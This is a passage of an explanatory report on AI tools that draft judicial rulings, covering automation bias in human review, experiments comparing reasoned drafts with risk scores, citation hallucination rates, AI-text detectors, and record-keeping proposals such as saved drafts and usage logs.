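The time saved would matter less in court. Across the seven requirements, students took nearly six minutes per case without the tool and a little over four with it. The court's staff already average four minutes. If they used the tool as carefully as the students did, they might make better decisions but not process requests any faster.

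The tool did little to help students catch the most serious defects. In each group, 11 reviews involved a defect that should have barred judgment, and students caught eight of these without the tool and nine with it. The court had caught none of the six such defects in its sample. The students had a written checklist and more time, which probably explains most of the gap between them and the court. The tool helped more with inflated claims, where students caught 11 of 18 without it and 17 with it. With the tool, they also wrongly found a barring defect in 9% of valid cases, down from 18%.

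### When the tool was wrong

The accuracy figures imply that about 100 of the roughly 1,400 recommendations in the trial were wrong. Worledge and colleagues found that students using the tool corrected most of these errors, but students without it were right more often on the same items, which suggests some automation bias. The numbers were small for each requirement, but the pattern appeared across requirements.

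The tool's good advice made up for this, because students used it to correct many more of their own mistakes than they picked up from the tool. Still, students with the tool were only about one percentage point more accurate than the tool alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Since they caught most of its errors, they must also have overruled a fair number of its correct recommendations. They did slightly worse than the tool alone at judging whether the request matched the complaint.

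Although the students came to the task fresh and had a checklist and links to the evidence, their review improved only slightly on the software's results. This casts some doubt on rules that rely on human review to make AI safe. Human review might add more in cases that involve discretion or the credibility of witnesses, which this trial did not include.

The researchers also tested the tool on its own for bias by changing defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender. Its average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups.

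The trial lasted four hours, which is too short to show what happens when staff stop opening the links after months of seeing the tool be right. Court staff have more experience than the students, and may be better at spotting bad advice or more inclined to hurry. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court.

A recommendation from the Default Assistant is more detailed than a risk score but less complete than a reasoned draft. It gives an answer and a reason for each requirement, but it does not weigh competing arguments or write the ruling. The designers attached quotations because earlier experiments had found that free-form explanations can make people accept wrong advice. The trial cannot show whether the quotations helped, because no group of students saw the answers without them.

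## Whether a reasoned draft wins more agreement than a score

A common worry about AI drafting is that, given the same case and the same machine error, an official is more likely to sign when the software supplies a draft with written reasons than when it supplies only a risk score.

The draft and the score have to contain the same error because a drafting tool may be more accurate than a scoring tool, and officials would then have good reason to agree with it more often. The claim is only about errors, since a draft that won extra agreement only when it was right would be an improvement.

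If the claim is true, it weakens the assumption, described by Akdemir and colleagues, that a judge who uses AI to help write an opinion keeps "ultimate epistemic control" of the decision.

The defendant in the earlier example missed two court dates, one of them while in hospital. The same mistake, counting both dates, could lead software to produce either a score of 5 out of 6 or a draft refusing release.

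### Why a draft might be harder to refuse

Anchoring is the tendency of a first figure or proposal to influence later judgment, even when there are good reasons to ignore it. In *The AI Law Professor*, a column for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, Martin (2026) calls an AI draft "the most seductive anchor imaginable" because it looks just like a lawyer's work. Thomson Reuters also describes a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring influenced decisions, and a later study in which irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences.

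The later study poses a problem for the claim because a score is also a number, so a "5 out of 6" could anchor a judge too. If a draft anchors more strongly, the text must be the reason. For example, a judge who starts from a page about missed court dates may never ask about the defendant's job or family.

A judge can keep an AI draft from anchoring the outcome by deciding the case first. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who tested AI on a voting-rights case, sometimes does this in areas of law he knows well and has AI draft the ruling only afterward, Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports. The draft can still affect his reasons.

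A judge who has to write reasons for following a score will probably consult the file, which contains the hospital record. A judge who receives a draft can skip this step because the reasons are already written. This difference disappears where the law requires no written reasons, since accepting a score is then as easy as signing a draft.

Effort also matters, because a judge can agree with a draft by signing it but has to rewrite it to disagree. With a score, either choice takes about the same work, since the judge writes the ruling anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

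Chatbots have narrowed the difference in effort between rejecting a draft and rejecting a score. A judge who disagrees with a draft can within minutes get one that reaches the opposite result, though discovering that the first draft was wrong takes as long as before. Rejecting a score can also take more work, for example under a rule that makes judges explain why they depart from it.

Officials who barely check a recommendation may not lose much public trust either. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, had 7,651 people evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought an algorithm deciding alone was less fair than a human. That gap vanished when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal. (Among Black liberals it only narrowed.)

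### Why a draft might be easier to refuse

The opposing argument is that an official can check a draft's reasons line by line against the file, but can't do this with a score. The defence lawyer can check them too. If a sentence about two missed court dates stays in the ruling, for example, the lawyer can produce a hospital record on appeal to explain the absences. A careful reader can also notice when a draft applies the wrong legal test or contradicts itself.

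A reasoned draft gives an official more reasons to agree than a score does, but also more chances to find a mistake. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much time the official has and the kind of mistake. An official can easily check a wrong date, but may not notice that a fact is missing, because the draft is just as persuasive without it.

### Experiments on explanations

Several recent experiments compare AI answers with and without reasons, though not in court cases. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI system. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, and varied whether the answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

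*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested 125 high-school graduates on harder material. They judged AI answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. Again half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The table gives the share of answers that participants accepted.

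| Study | What participants saw | Accepted when wrong | Accepted when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer alone | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| | Answer and explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| | Answer and sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| | Answer, explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer alone | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| | Answer and reasons for it | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| | Answer and reasons for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

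In both experiments, one-sided reasons raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 or 5 percentage points and of right answers by 11 to 14 points, so most of the extra agreement was with right answers.

One-sided reasons did better in Palod and colleagues' study than their description, "persuasive but not informative", suggests. Participants judged 58.3% of answers correctly with the reasons and 53.8% without them, and a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong. They accepted more wrong answers in total, by about four in every hundred judgments, but that increase could easily be chance in a group of 25 people.

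In 2021, before chatbots were widely used, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with AI recommendations whether or not the AI was right. Explanations in research from that period were often simpler than fluent text, such as highlighted features of the input, so the newer experiments are a better guide to the effect of a written draft.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues also offers some support for the argument about justification. Only 28% of participants had a follow-up question when a wrong answer came with an explanation, compared with 65% when it came alone. Participants were also more confident in their final answers when they saw an explanation. A judge who is similarly satisfied by a draft's reasoning has less reason to open the file.

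Participants accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but they still accepted 69.7% of them, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. One response claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half. Such contradictions should become rarer as models improve, leaving readers with fewer signs that an answer is wrong.

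Links to sources helped more, at least when no explanation came with them, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Those who did click rejected wrong answers more often, perhaps partly because they were more careful to begin with. The Default Assistant in Los Angeles put the quotations next to each recommendation, so reviewers could see the evidence without opening a link.

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw reasons for and against the answer accepted the fewest wrong answers of any group and more right ones than participants who saw the answer alone. A court could try something similar by asking for one draft that grants release and another that refuses it. The judge would then have twice as much to read, which would take up some of the time that drafting software is meant to save.

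These participants mostly could not work out the answers themselves, whereas a judge knows the law and has the file. The experiments also compare reasons with a bare answer, such as "yes", rather than with a score. With a score, the judge must still decide what the number means for the case.

### Written reasons against probabilities

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares written reasons with numbers. In the study, 80 university students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 suggested an answer to each, and the researchers chose the questions so that six suggestions were right and four were wrong. Each group of 20 students saw something different. "Recovered" means the student rejected a wrong suggestion and found the right answer.

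| What students saw | Agreed with right suggestions | Recovered from wrong ones | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With reasons by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With reasons by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The best evidence against the claim is that students who read the model's reasons accepted more good advice and recovered from more bad advice than students who saw probabilities. In a logic question, everything needed to test an argument is on the page, so a student who reads a bad argument can find the flaw. The probabilities helped less, and the model often assigned very high ones to its wrong answers.

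The evidence is weak, though. Students given reasons recovered from an error in 38 of 80 chances, and those given probabilities did so in 28 of 80, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper also reports identical test statistics for recovery and for overall accuracy, so one of them may be a mistake.

With picture puzzles the order was reversed. Students recovered from 16.2% of errors when they saw written reasons and from 37.5% when they saw probabilities. That difference was not statistically significant either, and the reasons and the probabilities came from different models. In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, 27 students saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

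A court case has something in common with both tasks. If a draft misreads a statute that it quotes, the judge can spot the flaw, as the LSAT students did. But if the draft leaves out the hospital record, the judge has to read the case file to find it.

### Summaries and highlighting

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested a milder form of ready-made text, one-sentence AI summaries. In the study, 206 students at nine American law schools read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answered questions about them. Some students got a summary of each complaint, some saw the complaint with highlighting on the words that had most influenced the summary, and others got both or neither.

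Highlighting cut the students' average time by 30%, from about 22 minutes to under 16. Summaries made no difference to the time, and students with both were slower than students with highlighting alone. All four groups answered 85% to 88% of the factual questions correctly. Neither highlighting nor summaries changed the students' views on whether the plaintiff should win.

The tool that directed students to the original document was therefore more useful than the one that gave them a substitute for part of it. Views on the merits stayed steady, which is mild evidence that AI text does not always sway its reader. But a one-sentence summary of the plaintiff's allegations proposes no outcome, so it contains much less that could persuade a reader than a draft ruling does.

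The experiment also could not test whether students catch errors, because it used only summaries that two attorneys had both rated fit to publish. Of 100 summaries, 58 met that standard. A follow-up that included some of the other 42 would be a better test of automation bias.

### How often judges depart from risk scores

Judges reject risk scores fairly often. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research, including the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court. In that trial, judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score, for some defendants and not for others. They overrode its recommendations about 30% of the time, and the score made no significant difference to how often their decisions turned out wrong.

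Even 70% overstates the score's influence, because a judge who would have released someone anyway also counts as following a recommendation to release. In a laboratory study that measured changes of mind directly, participants revised their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

Studies elsewhere, which Nielsen and colleagues summarise, found mixed effects:

- In Virginia, judges were more lenient with young defendants than the score recommended and harsher with Black defendants. The overall rate of imprisonment did not fall, though the state had introduced the score partly to keep nonviolent offenders out of prison.
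- In Travis County, Texas, judges detained fewer people before trial and set fewer money bonds after the county introduced a score in 2013.
- In Polk County, Iowa, a randomised trial found more lenient decisions and also more very strict ones.

A score's influence also tends to fade, perhaps because judges return to their old habits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far does not suggest over-reliance.

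Because judges often override scores, drafts could win much more agreement than scores do, but this does not establish that they would. Frequent overrides also do not prove that judges check carefully. In a study of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm and others made worse ones. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although such an address does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. A judge with that habit would override many sound recommendations and could still miss the hospital stay.

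There seems to be no comparable override rate for drafts. The JudgeGPT logs in Pakistan, for example, record judges' requests but not the decisions they signed.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether officials agree more often with a reasoned draft than with a score. Such a test would give some officials drafts and others scores for the same legal cases, with the same machine errors.

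Indirect evidence suggests that officials agree with drafts more often than with scores overall. It is less certain that they also agree more often with drafts that contain errors, and this probably depends on the error. A hurried official seems more likely to sign a draft that omits a fact than to follow a score that ignores the same fact, because only the draft removes the need to write reasons. An official with time to read may be more likely to catch a mistake in a draft than in a score if the mistake is visible in the text.

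A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Researchers could take closed bail files on which software had made real errors and randomly assign judges to see either a score or a draft. As at work, judges who saw only a score would have to write reasons in every case, while those who saw a draft would have to write them only when they rejected it. The main obstacle is the sample size. To reliably distinguish catching 30% of errors from catching 40%, each group would have to face about 350 errors, or somewhat more because decisions by the same judge are similar. At five errors per judge, that means at least 70 judges in each group.

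### An illustration with 1,000 cases

In a hypothetical experiment, software makes recommendations in 1,000 bail cases and is wrong in 50. One group of officials sees each recommendation as a score, and the other sees it as a draft decision.

| | Score | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 50 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 20 (40%) | 15 (30%) |
| Errors signed | 30 | 35 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 95 of 950 (10%) | 38 of 950 (4%) |
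| Overall agreement | 88.5% | 94.7% |

Officials agree with drafts in 62 more cases than with scores, but only five of those are machine errors. Whether the claim is true depends on the catch rate, which is the share of the 50 errors that officials notice and reject. If officials had caught 50% of the errors in drafts instead of 30%, they would have signed only 25 of them, fewer than with scores. The claim would then be false, but overall agreement with drafts would have fallen only from 94.7% to 93.7%. A court that tracked only its override rate would hardly notice the change.

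A court choosing between the two tools also needs to know how often each is wrong. The number of errors officials sign equals the number the tool makes multiplied by the share they miss. If the drafting tool made 40 errors instead of 50 and officials still caught 30% of them, they would sign 28, slightly fewer than the 30 they signed with scores.

Rejecting good advice does harm too. If every rejection of a sound recommendation is a mistake, the officials in the table make 125 wrong decisions with scores and 73 with drafts. Even if the claim is true, then, drafts could still produce better results. In practice some of those rejections would be defensible, because two careful judges can disagree about bail.

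### Drafts that lean differently from judges

The illustration assumes that everyone can agree on what counts as an error. A draft can also lean towards one kind of outcome without stating anything false. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

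Sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which responded strongly to precedent, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture by Posner, reports a similar contrast in a later test about which jurisdiction's law should apply. The AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the judges reached different results and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

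GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may lean differently. But if judges agree with drafts more often than with scores, any leaning in the model could spread through a court's rulings. Suppose a judge would have shown a sympathetic defendant some mercy, but receives a well-argued draft that shows none. Checking it line by line turns up nothing to reject, because every precedent is real and every fact is correct. The draft also gives the judge an argument against mercy, which a score for the risk of missing court would not.

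Some people would welcome the change, since two defendants who did the same thing arguably should not get different results because one is more likeable. Posner is doubtful, pointing out that law students also apply rules rigidly and asking whether anyone would want them as judges.

He also questioned whether the reasons in a model's draft are what produced its decision. If they are not, a judge who checks every line learns that the outcome can be justified, but not why the software produced it. The judge may need to ask whether an equally sound draft could have supported the opposite outcome.

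## Whether delegated reasoning can be detected

A judge who signs an AI draft at least knows whether they read it. The parties, the appeal court and researchers can only infer this from the signed ruling and any traces the software left.

| Trace | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Leftover chatbot phrase** | Someone pasted in AI text and did not proofread that page | Any draft that someone tidied |
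| **Fabricated authority** | Nobody checked that citation | Drafts with sound citations |
| **AI-text detector** | A model probably wrote the passage | Rewritten text, and who decided |
| **Usage log** | Who used the court's tool, when, and perhaps what they asked | Tools outside the court's system |
| **Saved first draft** | What the official changed | Whether the official read the rest |
| **Voluntary disclosure** | How the official describes the use | Officials who say nothing |

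### Clues that depend on a mistake

Chatbot text left in a decision, as in the Esquel and Spanish cases, is most revealing if it includes the judge's instruction, but deleting the text takes seconds.

Anyone with a legal database can prove that a cited authority is fabricated, but the fabrication is weaker evidence of AI use than it seems. In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported on a Quebec Superior Court decision with apparently fictitious citations, but according to National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication, nobody has established that AI was responsible. Lawyers also made citation errors before chatbots existed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a checking tool that found several such errors in older briefs to state supreme courts.

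Even if AI invented a case cited in a decision, the false citation shows only that nobody checked it. The judge may have decided alone and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases.

Most known cases, apart from those in which officials disclosed their use of AI, came to light through blunders. Better models, and retrieval that supplies real case law, should make blunders rarer without making officials read more carefully. Delegation could then become harder to detect even as it continued or grew. How far this has happened depends partly on how often current tools still get citations wrong.

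### Citation errors in 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They looked up more than 8,000 citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name and the citation belonged to different cases. The last column of the table is calculated from their rates, on the assumption that errors are independent.

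| Model | Hallucinated citations | Chance of at least one in a ruling with ten citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% | 94% |
| GPT-4o (mid-2024) | 1.23% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 (late 2025) | 6.57% | 49% |

The rate of hallucinated citations did not fall steadily, so they may not disappear soon. But even at GPT-5.1's rate, about half of AI-drafted rulings with ten citations would contain no hallucinated ones, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.1.

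Courts are more likely to buy legal research tools that use retrieval. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh 2025) found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from earlier Lexis and Westlaw tools. These include answers that cite a real source for a claim it does not support, so the rate of invented cases was lower.

More recent tests measure wrong answers rather than invented citations, and their results conflict. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%, while answering yes to everything would have scored 50%. The answer key, which government lawyers compiled, had gaps, so the tools may have done somewhat better than these scores. In an October 2025 benchmark, however, legal tools and ChatGPT equalled or beat lawyers on accuracy,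 according to LawSites' *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025). That test had 200 questions and did not include the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted.

Retrieving sources has not stopped legal AI tools from inventing cases. Charlotin lists three American decisions from late April 2026 about filings with fabricated cases, and names a LexisNexis product or Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel as the tool used. These decisions don't show how often the leading legal tools invent citations, and there seems to be no published 2026 figure.

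A real case cited for a point it does not support is harder to spot. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that by October 2026 a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which included this error. To test how models come to make it, Demir gave six language models, most of them on low reasoning settings, passages from court opinions and a list of possible holdings for the cited case. In the items where the correct holding had been removed, the models still picked one 38% to 86% of the time instead of answering "none".

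Checking software catches citations to an unrelated case more reliably than citations to the wrong page of the right case. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real citations and asked 14 model configurations whether the cited text supported the claim. They caught 93% to 100% of the citations he had swapped for an unrelated case. When he kept the right case but changed the page, they caught only 37% to 61% in court opinions. The version of GPT-4o that caught the most also rejected 35% of the valid citations.

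The warning signs still exist, but they are getting harder to find. A judge can also run checking software before signing, which would remove the most obvious errors from a draft even if nobody had opened the case file.

### How accurate AI-text detectors are

Readers rarely do much better than chance at recognising AI text, according to studies that Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, review. Software does far better. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words:

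- They wrongly flagged 0% to 4% of passages by human authors.
- They missed at most 1% of passages that AI had written from a short prompt.
- They missed 10% to 18% when the AI had first seen five samples of an author's work and imitated the style. In scientific writing they missed 24% to 29%.

None of the passages came from legal writing, and each was written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, whereas a signed ruling is often a mixture. The imitation test is probably the best guide to detecting text from a tool such as the one in Los Angeles, which receives samples of the judge's writing. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* summarises an earlier study in which detectors were less accurate on passages of under 50 words, so they might miss the two generated sentences that decide a case.

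### An illustration with 10,000 rulings

Suppose a court system issues 10,000 rulings, and AI drafted 1,000 of them. A detector catches 90% of the AI drafts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | AI-drafted | Not AI-drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,910 |

One flag in eleven is wrong, which is too many if a flag alone can start disciplinary proceedings. If AI had drafted only 100 of the rulings, the detector would raise 90 correct flags and 99 false ones. The earlier study suggests that institutions set a tolerable false-positive rate, such as 0.5%, and then compare detectors at that rate. A 0.5% rate would halve the false flags here, but the detector would probably miss more AI-drafted rulings.

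Even the 900 correct flags do not show whether the judge or the AI decided the case. One judge may have studied the file, reached a decision and had AI write up the reasons, while another may have signed an AI draft without reading it. A judge who asked a chatbot who should win and then wrote the ruling without help would get no flag.

Detectors are better suited to estimating the share of rulings drafted by AI. In this example, the detector flags 9.9% of rulings. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate leaves 8.9%, and dividing that by 0.89 (the 90% catch rate minus the 1%) gives the true share, 10%. This method depends on knowing the catch rate. If judges' tools imitated their style and the detector caught only 70% of AI-drafted rulings, the same calculation, still assuming 90%, would give just under 8%.

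Researchers can measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing by testing it on documents from before ChatGPT. Suvanto and colleagues set aside such documents in their study of the British and Swedish parliaments, which found a steady rise in undisclosed AI text from 2022. Another study found AI text in one in five complaints in US federal courts, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*. The closest equivalent for judges' own rulings is a study from Pakistan, in which Mehmood and colleagues found more AI-classified text in rulings by judges who had JudgeGPT.

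### An illustration with 1,000 scores

A risk score leaves a better record if the court keeps both the recommendation and the official's decision, because anyone with access to the records can then calculate how often officials override the recommendations. If officials depart from 20 of 1,000 recommendations, for example, the override rate is 2%.

An override rate that low is ambiguous, but the records allow further checks. If an audit later finds that 50 of the recommendations were wrong, officials must have followed at least 30 of them, regardless of how carefully they say they reviewed them. The court could also check whether overrides become rarer as the backlog grows.

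When software drafts a ruling, the signed version usually replaces the draft. Without the draft, nobody can tell whether the official signed it unchanged or rewrote it completely, or calculate how often officials override the software.

Keeping the first draft solves only part of this problem, because the judge may have specified the outcome in the instruction. A judge who types "write a ruling refusing bail" will get a refusal. If every judge worked this way, the override rate would be close to zero even though the judges had decided every case. An auditor needs the instruction as well as the draft to tell whether the judge or the software chose the outcome.

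### Saved drafts in police work

American police forces have already argued over whether to keep AI drafts. Axon's Draft One software writes police reports from body-camera audio. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) found that the software discarded its draft as soon as the officer closed the window. An Axon manager said the company designed it this way to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for its customers. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed an acknowledgement, but not what the officer had changed.

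Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required each such report to include a sentence disclosing the use of AI, so it was able to find more than 3,000 of them with a keyword search.

California's *Penal Code section 13663* now requires a police report written partly or fully with AI to name the program and carry a notice. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) now lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", so the company now seems able to keep drafts.

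The guide also describes two optional checks on whether officers read their drafts. The software can insert obvious errors that the officer must remove before submitting the report, or it can require a minimum amount of editing. Planted errors are the better test, although they show only that someone skimmed the page. An official can meet an editing quota by swapping synonyms, and a judge with a sound draft would have to change it for no reason. Planting errors in court rulings would be risky, because a missed error could change someone's rights. EFF reports that a bug let officers get around Axon's safeguards at least three times.

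If courts saved the AI draft, a reviewer could compare it with the final decision, much as reviewers could compare texts in *Anderson* and *Cojocaru*. The reviewer could see, for example, that the judge had added a missing hospital record or reversed the outcome. An unchanged draft would not show whether the judge had delegated the reasoning, since a careful judge may have found nothing to correct.

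### Clerks, scores and secret deliberation

Many judges would object that nobody has ever seen their clerks' drafts either. EFF argues that an AI draft deserves its own record because, unlike an officer's typing, it comes from a second party. But so does a clerk's draft, so in a court that argument would require keeping those too. A better reason to treat AI differently is that a clerk has normally read the file, can tell the judge what seemed doubtful, and can write only so many rulings a week. Software removes the limit on the number of rulings, so a judge can sign far more than anyone in chambers has had time to think about.

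The advantage of scores is also smaller than a percentage suggests, because a record that a judge followed a score does not show how much weight the judge gave it. Still, each of the 20 overrides in the example proves that an official departed from the software, which cannot be shown from a signed draft without its first version.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because in some legal systems judges' deliberations are secret by law. Chubut's high court relied on that secrecy when it restored the Esquel conviction. A judge's instructions to a chatbot would probably count as deliberation in such systems, so the parties could not see them. A court could keep the records sealed and publish only totals, such as how often signed outcomes differ from the first draft. But whoever holds the sealed records gains power over judges. On China's Faxin platform, for example, performance dashboards use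 records of each judge's overrides.

### What better records would cost

Logging takes little effort once a court supplies its own tool, because the software can do it automatically, as Brazil's resolution requires, but it covers only that tool. In Pakistan, more than half of the judges without JudgeGPT were regularly using generative AI. If judges dislike being logged, some will use a chatbot on their own phones, which leaves the court no record and may expose confidential data. Stored instructions are also sensitive, since they can contain a judge's half-formed doubts about a witness.

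A judge could also write a few lines before opening the draft, recording a provisional outcome and the main reasons for it. Of all the proposals, this one would give the most direct evidence of who decided. If the judge wrote "grant bail", the draft proposed refusal and the judge signed the refusal, the software probably changed the result. Over many cases, a court could see how often judges changed their view to match the draft and whether they were right to.

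If each note took five minutes, a Shenzhen judge with 744 cases a year would spend 62 hours a year writing notes. For the Los Angeles staff who have four minutes for each default judgment, the notes would more than double the work. Writing a note may also make a judge less willing to reconsider a view that should remain open. To avoid the problem in the Cali case, judges would have to write the note after hearing both sides. The note's timestamp proves little if the judge had already consulted another chatbot, and a busy judge could type "dismiss" in every note.

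Disclosure is the easiest remedy for the court. The losing party knows to check the ruling more closely, and a standard phrase makes such rulings searchable, as in Palm Beach County. But a bare notice doesn't distinguish a judge who used AI to correct some grammar from one who delegated the decision, and if every ruling carried it, people would stop noticing. Disclosure may also prompt appeals against sound rulings, and when it is voluntary, only honest judges face that risk. A description of what the AI did, like Judge McNall's in *Evans*, is more useful, but it takes longer to write and readers still have to trust it.

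A court that can't do all of this for every case could use samples. It could keep the instructions and first drafts for all 10,000 rulings in the example and have a judge from another court compare 500 of those rulings, chosen after signature, with the files. At half an hour each, that would take 250 hours. Provisional views are harder to sample because judges have to be asked for them before seeing the draft. They would then know which cases were in the sample and might read those drafts more carefully than the rest.
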